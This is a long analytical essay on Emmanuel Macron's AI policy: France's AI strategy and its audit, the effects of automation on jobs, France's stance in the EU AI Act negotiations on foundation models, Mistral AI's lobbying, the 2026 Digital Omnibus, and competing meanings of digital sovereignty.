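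France did much better at developing AI. It had one developer of generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France also climbed from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The cluster money can't explain much of this, since so little of it had arrived. Earlier research spending, the supercomputer and private investors are more plausible causes, and the auditors also credit the network of researchers, founders and funders that the strategy helped build.

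Antoine Valentin, a member of parliament, later submitted a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasting the government's presentation of France as a first-rank AI power with the auditors' findings. Both descriptions are fair, because France had become good at producing AI companies but was still slow to use AI products.

### Health data and the cost of waiting

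Medicine was the example Macron returned to most readily. At the summit he praised the French medical AI company Owkin and the researchers at Villejuif, a centre of cancer research near Paris. The claim that inaction is dangerous is also most persuasive in medicine, because a tool that finds tumours earlier cannot save lives until it is approved.

France had a head start here because its public health insurance holds records on nearly the whole population. In 2019 the state set up the Health Data Hub to open such records to researchers, including those training AI. The hub stored its data in Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, said it could not completely rule out requests for access from American intelligence services. The government promised to move the hub to a European provider within two years but missed the deadline. In January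 2022 it dropped its request for the data protection authority's permission to hold a copy of the main national database. In July 2025 it announced a tender for a sovereign host, to open in summer 2026. Meanwhile, research teams could wait more than six months for clearance to use the records.

The Cour des comptes complains that officials focused on where to store the data and never weighed the medical benefits of using it against the actual risk. This applies Macron's argument for speed to a specific case, and the argument is strong because the patients who lose from delay don't know who they are and so can't protest, whereas a leak would be front-page news. But a whole country's medical records can't be made private again once they are out, and Macron himself had warned in 2018 that private companies might abuse them. Pointing out that delay does harm doesn't settle such a case. That requires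 an estimate of how many patients faster access would help, which the officials had not made.

Public services have the same problem on a smaller scale. The first phase of the strategy supported 46 AI projects in the administration, including software to reduce errors in traffic fines and to spot companies heading for trouble. The auditors found these projects interesting but isolated. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), a team of state inspectors, report that up to 40 percent of civil servants may be using AI tools without any official framework, which they see as both a sign of appetite for AI and a source of risk. If an official pastes a citizen's file into a public chatbot, for example, the state loses control of that file. Slow official adoption may therefore have made AI use in government less safe.

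### The robots argument

In the CNBC interview, Andrew Ross Sorkin told Macron that the head of Mistral AI saw a revolution in the workplace as AI's biggest risk. Macron answered that it would be a revolution "for good and bad". He was sure productivity would rise, and when Sorkin suggested this might mean fewer jobs, he agreed that many people would have to retrain. In the 1990s, he said, people had called robots awful and predicted that they would replace jobs. He argued that high-wage economies that adopted robots kept their industry, but said of France, "We didn't want to have robots" and "We destroyed much more industrial capacity".

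This is partly right. France installed fewer robots per worker than Germany, and manufacturing now accounts for about a tenth of its economy, against about a fifth in Germany. But the comparison doesn't show that a shortage of robots closed French factories. Carmakers buy a large share of all industrial robots, so a country that keeps its car plants will have more robots even if the plants stayed open for other reasons, such as lower costs or better products.

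Studies of individual companies get closer to cause and effect. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, in *Competing with Robots* (2020), followed 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and took on more staff, as Macron would expect. However, they grew at the expense of competitors, and employment across the industry fell. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, looked at French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015 and found that automation raised employment in plants, firms and whole industries. At industry level the gain was clear only where French firms faced foreign competition. (Philippe Aghion is not a distant observer: he advised Macron's 2017 campaign and co-chaired the commission on AI that reported to the president in March 2024.)

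The two teams disagree about industries but agree that a firm that automates tends to win business from firms that don't. If those firms are in Spain or Poland, France gains, and Macron's advice is good for France. It is weaker as advice for every country, because countries that all automate at once can't all take customers from one another, though they would still get cheaper goods.

Even Germany, which kept its factories, did not keep all its factory jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that German regions with more exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained as many in services. Workers already in the plants mostly stayed, often in new roles. Young people were affected more because the plants hired fewer of them.

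Whether any of this applies to AI depends on which products people buy more of when prices fall. A French software exporter that uses AI to cut its prices may win foreign customers and hire. An insurer's claims office in Orléans probably won't hire, because people don't take out a second home policy when the first becomes slightly cheaper. A lot of office work is like that of the claims office. Retraining also assumes that workers can move to jobs that machines do badly. That was a safe assumption with welding robots, but it becomes less safe as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

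Early evidence on AI and employment is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment among their older colleagues held steady. A slump in technology hiring may explain some of that fall, although the pattern remained when they allowed for shocks to individual firms. If the finding holds up, young people are again the ones kept out of jobs. Both studies measured the effects of early tools, so later tools could have larger effects.

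Macron told CNBC that the question was how AI could be "at the service of humanity" and not "a substitute of humanity, which is awful project". The American study bears directly on this distinction. In its payroll data, losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself, rather than in those where it mostly helps a person do it. But moments after drawing this distinction, Macron welcomed AI as a substitute for "bad jobs", provided that he could maximise the number of good ones. He didn't say who decides which jobs are bad, and someone who enters invoices may find the work dull but still prefer it to being unemployed at 55.

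His answer for that person was retraining, the part of the programme that France carried out least. The Cour des comptes found that the country was still behind in adapting education and adult training to AI, an area where it considers the stakes considerable and the risks high. The clusters aim to provide continuing education to 19,000 people a year by 2030, in a workforce of about 30 million. If the argument about robots is a bargain in which workers accept the machines and the state helps them move to better jobs, the state had hardly begun to provide that help.

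### From "a good position" to "not in the race"

Macron's description of Europe's position seems to have quickly become more pessimistic. In June 2023 he said that "we're in a good position in continental Europe", according to French Tech Journal. On 6 February 2025 he told CNN "We are not in the race today" and "We are lagging behind", Ataman and Quest reported.

Macron made different comparisons in the two remarks. In 2023 he ranked France among its neighbours, and "continental" left out Britain, which he put slightly ahead. In the same answer he said that the United States and China were "moving much faster than we French and Europeans". In 2025 he compared Europe with those two countries. On both occasions he believed that France led the continent but trailed far behind America.

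Computing power had also become more important, and Ataman and Quest put Europe's share of the world's supply at only 3 to 5 percent. American companies had just announced enormous spending on data centres, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model. France was in a stronger position than in 2023, because Mistral AI was now selling products and there were more start-ups around it.

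The purpose of Macron's remarks had changed more than the facts. He wanted the Paris summit to be a "wake up call" for Europe, and he used the CNN interview to demand easier investment, simpler rules and an end to "some crazy regulations". He also feared that Europe would become a mere consumer of AI. A leader who wants 26 other governments to change course has reason to stress how far behind they are. Investors need a more optimistic message, and the government gave them one in a dossier, dated the same day as the CNN interview, that presented France as an AI champion. Four days later, celebrating €109 billion of private investment, Macron told the summit "We are back in the race now", though he was speaking of data centres.

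Institut Thomas More (2025), a French think tank, calls Macron's digital rhetoric in 2025 increasingly "incantatoire", as if repeating the words could bring about the result. That criticism is too harsh on the start-ups and research, which were real. It better fits his rhetoric about the four days in February, because no country can rejoin a race in four days and most of the data centres he was celebrating did not yet exist.

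## Regulating uses and not the technology

Macron wanted AI companies to move quickly, and from 2023 he worried that European law would slow them down. He therefore favored rules on how people use AI, with as few as possible on the technology itself.

The AI Act began with much the same approach. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, and the final law still does. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest free. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of the European Parliament, estimates that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems are high-risk.

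A foundation model has no single intended use, so it did not clearly fit into the 2021 scheme. The 2023 dispute was about whether the developers of such models should also have legal duties.

Macron had already defended regulation at UNESCO in November 2018, when he cited the GDPR as proof that rules build trust. That law fits the idea of use-based rules quite well, because it covers what organisations do with personal data, whatever software they run. But in the same speech he said he wanted the largest platforms to be liable for hateful posts their users write. Companies that "organize and analyse content for advertising purposes", he said, "should not escape all liability". By that reasoning, a chatbot developer shares the blame when someone misuses the chatbot, because it shapes a general tool and profits from it.

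### June 2023: "too slowly" and "too rigid"

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers. At VivaTech that day, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI told Macron that regulation was necessary but that Parliament's version could hamper innovation. Mensch asked how it could "evolve in the right direction", according to French Tech Journal.

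Macron replied that Europe was "regulating too slowly", but that he was also "very cautious" about making rules "too rigid". He called the EU's discussions a "good debate", then predicted that by the time the rules came out, "we'll have regulated on presuppositions and knowledge that are almost already obsolete", as Corbet reported.

The complaints are compatible. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and some of the rules would not apply until 2026. A law that takes five years to take full effect will partly describe an older technology, and looser wording makes it last longer. That is a reason to write general duties, such as "test for serious dangers before release", but not to put them on users instead of developers. A list of high-risk uses also goes out of date, since nobody drafting one in 2021 would have thought of everything people now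 do with chatbots.

In a longer quotation from the same event, in an article by the law firm Kramer Levin, Macron asks to "participate in regulation, but with the broadest possible scope", and says a tighter scope would create more rigidity. By scope he probably meant the number of countries that share the rules, because a request for broader rules would be odd from someone afraid of overregulation, and he also called that day for talks that would include Britain and the United States.

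### November 2023: France, Germany and Italy object

Parliament's version of the AI Act added an Article 28b, which put new duties on the companies that provide foundation models and not on those that use them (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023). Providers would have to manage risks and document their models well enough for other companies to build on them safely. Independent experts would test each model before it went on sale and regularly afterwards.

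National governments had already moved in this direction in November 2022, when the Council added "general-purpose" systems to its own draft. A year later Spain, which was chairing the Council, was negotiating a two-tier compromise that would impose stricter duties on the most powerful models than on the rest.

The compromise ran into trouble on 9 November 2023, when some governments rejected any rules for foundation models at a meeting of a technical committee of the Council. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Tech Policy Press calls the rejection a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their own AI companies. Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

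Macron gave his public support a week later. In a video message on 17 November for the launch of Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory with almost €300 million from private backers, he said that regulation "must be controlled, not punitive, to preserve innovation". He added that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Space Daily's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023), an Agence France-Presse story.

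The three governments explained what they wanted in Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", as diplomats call an unofficial proposal. They agreed that the EU needed a comprehensive law, but they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division into two tiers. In place of these they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work like this:

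1. Every developer of a foundation model publishes a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. It could include the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.
2. A governance body helps to write the guidelines and may check the cards.
3. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the body makes suspected violations public.
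4. Nobody pays a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly ignore reported breaches during an observation period, the EU can create sanctions after a further study.

The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction. Companies would have to publish a card, but until the EU created sanctions, they would risk only embarrassment for publishing a poor one. Embarrassment puts some pressure on a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but very little on one that gives its model away.

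The three governments proposed exempting foundation models from enforceable rules, at least at first, but they expected developers to disclose quite a lot. Some critics overstated the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* said that the three countries wanted to exempt foundation models from regulation entirely.

### The argument

Macron gave the conclusion of the French argument in a sentence and left the reasons to others. With the joint paper and Mensch's statements filling the gaps, it has four steps:

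1. A foundation model has no fixed purpose, and its risks come from what people do with it.
2. Duties on the model therefore burden all its harmless uses along with the few harmful ones.
3. The burden is heaviest for young companies, and Europe's developers are young, while their American rivals are rich.
4. So the law should have binding rules for uses and leave developers to codes of conduct.

Macron cared most about the third step, but it supports a different conclusion. If the worry is that small European developers can't afford to comply, the obvious answer is to put the heavy duties only on the biggest companies, which was the point of the two tiers. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that a tiered approach would let competitors to the major AI companies "emerge without onerous restrictions", according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.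 The three governments rejected tiers without giving a reason. Perhaps they expected their champions to grow into the upper tier and didn't want to penalise their success.

Mensch defended the first and most important step on 16 November 2023, the day before Macron's video message, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) copied to his blog. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," Mensch wrote. People have used C, a programming language, to write both operating systems and viruses. The law bans the viruses, and engineers strengthen the networks that viruses attack. Mensch described a foundation model as an even more abstract way of programming a computer than C, and saw nothing in its behaviour that justified treating it differently.

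He was right that a general tool does far more good than harm, and that banning every tool with a criminal use would leave very few tools. But a model's greater abstraction also makes it more dangerous than a programming language. Someone who wants to write a virus in C has to know how, while someone with a capable enough model only has to describe what he wants. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, which nobody can do with a programming language.

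Mensch also called the foundation model an engine and said that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". European aviation authorities, however, certify aircraft engines separately, before they approve the aircraft that carry them, because an airline could not find a flaw in a turbine blade by checking how it uses the plane.

### One model, three users

A European company might have a model that can teach chemistry, write computer code and help someone break into a hospital's network, while the law regulates only how it is used.

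A school buys a tutoring service built on the model. The service's owner is easy to find and knows the pupils are fourteen, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for how the tutor treats them. If the service also grades the pupils, it counts as high-risk and strict duties apply. Use-based regulation works well here, and better than rules on the model alone, because the model's developer can't foresee every classroom.

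A freelance programmer then asks the same model for a payment page. The code has a security flaw, and thieves use it to steal customers' card numbers. Writing code is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act would add no obligations here, but the shop that ran the page is responsible for the leak under the GDPR and can take legal action against the programmer. This is tolerable for one bad page. If the model makes the same mistake for 50,000 programmers, each shop will discover the problem separately, and only the model's developer can fix the model itself.

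The third user is the attacker. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, so he is clearly guilty. But he won't fill in a risk assessment, and the police may never find him if he is anonymous or abroad. No law-abiding business stands between him and the model, so only the developer could have acted beforehand, by testing whether the model can plan such an attack and training it to refuse. If the developer lets people download the model, as Mistral AI did with its first one, it can't withdraw the model afterwards, so it has to test before release.

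A defender of the French position could say that the attacker would simply use another model, and that the hospital should fix its network, which protects it against everyone. That is good advice for the hospital. It is less convincing as a reason to ask nothing of the developer, since many hospitals will be slow to fix their networks and a model that refuses at least costs the attacker time. The three governments half accepted this themselves. Their paper says that codes of conduct would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which only makes sense if the developer has some responsibility for abuse. They differed from Parliament on whether anyone could force the developer to meet it. (A preference for rules on uses is also compatible with any view of much larger disasters.)

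### Who carries the burden

Someone has to make an AI product safe, so giving developers fewer duties can leave their customers with more. This was the main complaint of Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, a *Le Monde* article they signed with eleven other AI specialists. Yoshua Bengio helped pioneer the techniques behind current AI. The signatories thought it neither fair nor desirable to put the burden almost entirely on companies that build on foundation models, because even the people who design these models don't understand exactly how they work. They feared for French strengths such as aircraft, cars and energy, where manufacturers have sold their products on reliability for decades and might be held solely responsible for an unreliable component.

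A twelve-person firm in Nantes might sell hiring software built on another company's model. The law would require the firm to show that its product treats applicants fairly. If the model marks down women who have taken career breaks, the firm may find this out by testing, but it can't inspect the training data, and a supplier a thousand times its size has little reason to help. Stanford CRFM also pointed to this imbalance in bargaining power and called it "myopic" to place all burdens on such firms. *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, described the likely result as a paradox in which the developers of the most powerful systems would be the least regulated.

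Under the joint paper's proposal, the firm in Nantes would receive a model card, which might include studies of bias. The card would help if it was accurate. If it wasn't, the firm could complain, but the supplier would not be fined.

European businesses were divided on the question. DigitalEurope, an industry association whose members include developers of foundation models, opposed the two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements on the models. CFG counts more than 45,000 small digital firms in favour of such requirements. Macron usually spoke of protecting European innovation as if it were a single interest, but Europe had a handful of companies that trained large models and tens of thousands that would use them. According to France's national auditors, the country's AI strategy had done worst at getting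 ordinary companies to use AI, and unclear responsibility for a supplier's model gives cautious companies another reason to delay.

The burden on developers was partly a factual question. Stanford CRFM estimated the technical cost of 16 disclosures that every developer might make. It rated 13 of them "minimal", reasoning that a company already knows how much computing power it used or what its model is for. The exceptions were the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and the risks and what the developer had done about them. The researchers left out legal costs, which may well be the larger part for a small company, and could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for the most powerful models. They asked developers who complained about costs to name the specific items that were too expensive, a fair request that Macron could also have made.

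### The deal, and Toulouse

By early December France was the firmest of the three. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 4 December that France still wanted "regulated self-regulation" while other governments were more flexible. Negotiators reached a political agreement four days later, after a final session that lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, called it a "launchpad for EU startups".

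The agreement included the two tiers that France had opposed. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* contrasts these tiers with the single, self-regulated category in the joint paper.

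France got part of what it wanted. The AI Act requires little of most developers beyond transparency, and it omits the independent tests that Parliament had wanted for every foundation model. Developers of open models, Mistral AI's speciality at the time, have to test them only if the models pose systemic risk. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* notes that this shifts responsibility to whoever adapts or uses the model, which is what Bengio and his co-signatories had warned about.

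Macron was still unhappy. Speaking in Toulouse on 11 December, he said that Europe could "decide to regulate much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but that it would then be regulating "things that we will no longer produce or invent", as translated in *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, an article on the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice. In light of these remarks, the "not a good idea" in Brussels Signal's headline most likely referred to regulating harder and sooner than everyone else, not to having an AI law. He added that if Europe lost "leaders or pioneers because of that", it would have to look at the rules again.

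In December he complained that Europe was regulating ahead of its competitors, though six months earlier he had complained that it regulated too slowly. These complaints are consistent if he wanted quick rules that other countries shared. But he could not make the United States or China adopt such rules, so in practice he was arguing for Europe to wait.

When Macron warned about competitors, he also left out that the AI Act applies to foreign companies when they sell in Europe. An American developer with customers in Munich has the same duties as Mistral AI. European companies do face a disadvantage, but it is narrower than he implied. A small company has fewer customers over which to spread the cost of compliance, and an American company can launch at home first and enter the European market later.

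Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, answered Macron in the *Financial Times* at the end of the month. Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* (2023) carries an extract in which she said the law would "not harm innovation and research, but actually enhance it", because it "creates predictability and legal certainty in the market". Companies that built or applied foundation models would know in advance what the authorities would look for.

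Legal certainty matters a lot to the firm in Nantes, whose customers won't buy hiring software that a court might ban next year. Vestager's reply did less to address Macron's main worry, because a clear rule can still cost a firm more than its rivals pay. Most of the certainty also didn't exist yet in December 2023, because the details depended on technical standards and a code of practice that nobody had written, and the Commission could move the threshold for systemic risk.

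### How France voted

France held out longer than any other country but gave in on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. That day, Insurance Journal's *France Now Backing EU AI Rules Ahead of Bloc Endorsement* (2024) cited an EU diplomatic source as saying that France's support was subject to "strict conditions".

The voting rules help explain why France gave in. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France alone has about 15 percent. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half, so they could have blocked the AI Act with any fourth country. According to a report carried by the Austrian site cur.at, Italy disliked the act but avoided a confrontation because it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject.

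The French government was also split. The economy ministry was critical, while the culture ministry wanted to protect authors and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) lists two objections that France finally dropped: that the threshold for systemic risk was too low, and that developers would have to reveal too much about the copyrighted works in their training data.

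The second point is hard to reconcile with what Macron said later. In October 2024 he praised the AI Act as a European victory for the rights of authors, but eight months earlier his government, apart from the culture ministry, had been trying to narrow the clause that lets authors find out whether a company has used their work.

The "strict conditions" had no legal force, since a government can't attach binding conditions to its vote. They listed what France would press for afterwards: room for competitive European models, protection of trade secrets, less paperwork for high-risk systems and a review of the threshold. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, wrote that the doubts had shifted to how the law would be implemented rather than disappeared.

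### Mistral AI's influence

Mistral AI was a few months old and had 22 employees when it became one of the most influential companies in the debate. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, makes the fullest case against the company, arguing that Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha "captured" the process together with the big American companies.

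Much of the evidence concerns access to policymakers. Mistral AI met the head of the European Commission department responsible for the AI Act just over two months after the company was created. Macron also invited it to dinner at the Élysée with another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu wasn't speaking for Mistral AI, and the quotation doesn't identify the announcement.

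The central figure is Cédric O, Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in Europe and America to get it. By the summer of 2023 he was running Mistral AI's EU relations, and the company had opened a lobbying office in Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). He helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies said that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He and Mensch also sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI.

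The French authority for transparency in public life had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that his shares in Mistral AI reportedly earned him €23 million, and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest. The group does not report that the authority found any breach. The lobbying ban, as the group describes it, would not cover lobbying in Brussels, but the group doesn't explain how his Mistral shares were compatible with the ban on owning shares in technology companies.

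This account is open to several objections. Mensch made his case openly, on a stage with Macron and in a public post, and he told Macron that regulation was necessary. A government that writes rules for foundation models has good reason to listen to the few people in the country who build them. Larger companies lobbied too. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all came to Europe to see political leaders, and 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. France was also not alone. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", as The Decoder reported.

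Mistral AI's lobbying probably strengthened a view that Macron was inclined to hold and gave him the words for it. Between the Council's draft of November 2022 and the joint paper a year later, the French position shifted towards what the company was asking for. But ChatGPT, Parliament's new article and the sudden appearance of French start-ups worth protecting all came in the same twelve months, and any of them might have swayed a president who had been anxious about missed technological revolutions since 2018. On 17 November Macron repeated an idea that Mensch had published the day before, but France had taken that side in the Council a week earlier.

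France lost on tiers, sanctions, copyright and the threshold, so "captured" is too strong a word for the result. But Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final law was "perfectly manageable for us", and when Corporate Europe Observatory was writing in March 2024, GPT-4 was the only system that reached the threshold. If Mensch was right, either the lobbying had worked or the danger to Mistral AI had never been as great as Macron said in Toulouse.

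In February 2024 Mistral AI announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute its models. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations, and reported that many participants had seen American companies lobby less towards the end. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Mistral was acting for Microsoft. American companies had an obvious reason to let a French start-up make an argument that also suited them, with or without a contract.

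### From "simplify" to the Digital Omnibus

By early 2025 Macron was talking less about uses and technologies and more about simplification. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), he said in a television interview on 9 February that he still wanted a minimum set of rules as a safety net. The next day, at the Paris summit, he promised to "simplify" at national and European level and to "synchronize with the rest of the world".

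Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* reported this as a promise to reduce oversight of AI. In the transcript, Macron does not mention the AI Act. He wanted to synchronise authorisations and clinical trials, among other things, and said the main problem was timing. A faster permit for a data centre does not weaken a job applicant's protection against a biased algorithm, so "simplification" covered some measures that almost nobody opposes and others that take away someone's rights. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, was more specific. She agreed with industry that Europe had "too much overlapping regulation" and promised to cut red tape, Gulf Times reported.

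The EU changed the law in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which amends several digital laws at once. Wery's legal analysis, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement* (2026), lists a later timetable, fewer duplicate rules for products that other laws already cover, and a ban on sexual deepfakes. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June and said in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the main provisions and the risk-based approach would stay. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

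The most important change delayed the duties for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as hiring, credit and education were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028.

The rules on models stayed on schedule. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *Les nouvelles règles de l'UE sur l'IA entrent en vigueur* (2026). The AI Office, part of the Commission, can now evaluate large models and check whether their developers comply, as 24matins' *AI Act : l’Union européenne obtient enfin de vrais leviers* (2026) explains. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

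In November 2023, Macron asked Europe to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology. By the end of 2026, the EU had done nearly the reverse. It could fine the developer of a model but had postponed most of the duties on the riskiest uses. The exceptions are the bans on certain practices, which have applied since February 2025, and the new ban on apps that make fake nude images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

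The Omnibus is much closer to what Macron asked for in 2025. It gave companies more time and fewer overlapping rules, and moved Europe a little closer to competitors that have no such law. He had also said in Toulouse that Europe should reconsider if the rules drove its pioneers away. It did reconsider, but the high-risk duties can't have driven anyone away because they had not yet taken effect. Mistral AI was still asking for more, and in 2026 it took a 22-point plan for faster AI development to Brussels, Space War reported.

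The delay sets back Macron's 2018 promise to guarantee that algorithms would be free of unfair bias. If hiring software turns down an applicant in Lyon next spring because of her age, she can still rely on the GDPR and the law against discrimination. But she will have to suspect the bias first, and the software's maker won't have to show that it checked for bias until the end of 2027.

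## Sovereignty: a European model between the United States and China

When Macron defended regulation at UNESCO in November 2018, he also argued against two foreign models of running the internet. Large private companies lead the model he called "Californian". He praised their achievements but did not want to hand over all his decisions to people nobody had elected. In the "Chinese" model, the government drives innovation and holds the main AI companies. Macron said he had "great respect" for this model, but that China did not share France's democratic preferences or its view of individual freedom.

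Macron wanted Europe to find a "new path" between the United States and China, with governments making the rules alongside companies, engineers and civil society. He had drawn much the same contrast at VivaTech in May 2018 and declared that France should invent the regulation of the new economy, according to Dalmont's *Politique numérique d'Emmanuel Macron* (2025), a hostile study for the Institut Thomas More. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, also mused that Europe could offer a third way for AI, according to Berggruen and Gardels's opinion piece *A Wakeup Call for Europe* (2018).

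In 2018, Macron's third way was about who makes the rules, and an American company could fit into it by obeying laws Europeans had voted for. By November 2025, he was mostly using "sovereignty" to talk about whose products Europeans buy.

### Three kinds of sovereignty

Macron uses the word for at least three things, and a country can have any of them without the others.

Legal sovereignty is the power to set rules for companies that operate in Europe, wherever they come from. Macron defended it on CNBC on 23 May 2024. He said that a government can't guarantee anyone's privacy if 90 percent of its citizens use American platforms that it can't regulate. In that case, he said, "a privately owned company in another geography" makes the key decisions, and he doubted that such a country was still a democracy.

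Industrial sovereignty is the ability to produce models, chips and computing power at home. Macron meant this kind of sovereignty at VivaTech on 11 June 2025, when he called a new French cloud service "our fight for sovereignty, for strategic autonomy", according to Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron*.

Cultural sovereignty means defending a society's language, creative work and values. At UNESCO in 2018, Macron presented copyright as protection against cultural "hegemony" on the internet. In New Delhi in February 2026, he extended the idea to other countries' languages, saying that AI that doesn't understand dialects "is not AI for all", according to Digital Watch. Privacy is one of these values, though Europe needs legal sovereignty to protect it.

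A European country exercises legal sovereignty when its data protection authority fines an American platform under the GDPR, even if Europe has no platform of its own. A French company that trained a model on pirated French novels would add to industrial sovereignty but damage cultural sovereignty. An American company that paid French publishers and offered a chatbot with excellent French would do more for French culture.

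Macron often moves between these meanings without saying so. At VivaTech in 2025 he celebrated a service that rents out computing power, but he said of AI, "It's about our intelligence, our culture, and our history" (Schenker, 2025, *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2025*). A data centre in France can run an American model as easily as a French one. Helping French culture takes training data in French and developers who care how well their model handles the language.

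Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, made the same leap on stage with Macron. He told Macron that a country's intelligence contains its people's history and values and "cannot be outsourced" (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, 2025, *VivaTech 2025*). Huang may well believe this, but Nvidia sells the chips that every country would need to follow his advice.

Cultural sovereignty can also bring Europe closer to the state-run internet that Macron rejected in 2018, when he contrasted it with Europe's. *Europe does not want to be the technological vassal*, an article from the French digital industry association Numeum, describes how "cognitive sovereignty" entered the debate around the Berlin summit of November 2025. The term covers both protecting young people from global platforms and controlling the content that shapes opinion. A government with the power to control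 that content would need strict limits on it to avoid moving towards the state-run model.

### Building AI to have a say in its rules

"My goal is to recreate a European sovereignty in AI," Macron said in 2018, in a remark that Berggruen and Gardels quote. He added that people who want to choose their own kind of society have to be "an acting part of this AI revolution". With his later remarks to CNBC, the reasoning goes like this:

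1. The people who build AI decide much of how it works, including how much personal data it collects.
2. Europeans differ from Americans and Chinese on such questions, especially on privacy.
3. A government with no AI companies of its own has little influence over the technology or over any international rules for it.
4. So Europe must build AI if it wants its preferences to count.

The GDPR makes the third step doubtful as it stands. Macron boasted at UNESCO that the regulation was becoming a global standard, and it had that influence because American companies did not want to lose about 450 million customers.

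A better version of this step, which Macron didn't spell out, is that a regulator can credibly tell a foreign company to obey or leave only if Europe can manage without the product. If every hospital in Europe relied on one American model, no regulator would dare to ban it, and the company would know that. A European model would only have to be adequate to make the threat believable, so on this argument Europe doesn't have to win a race with America and China.

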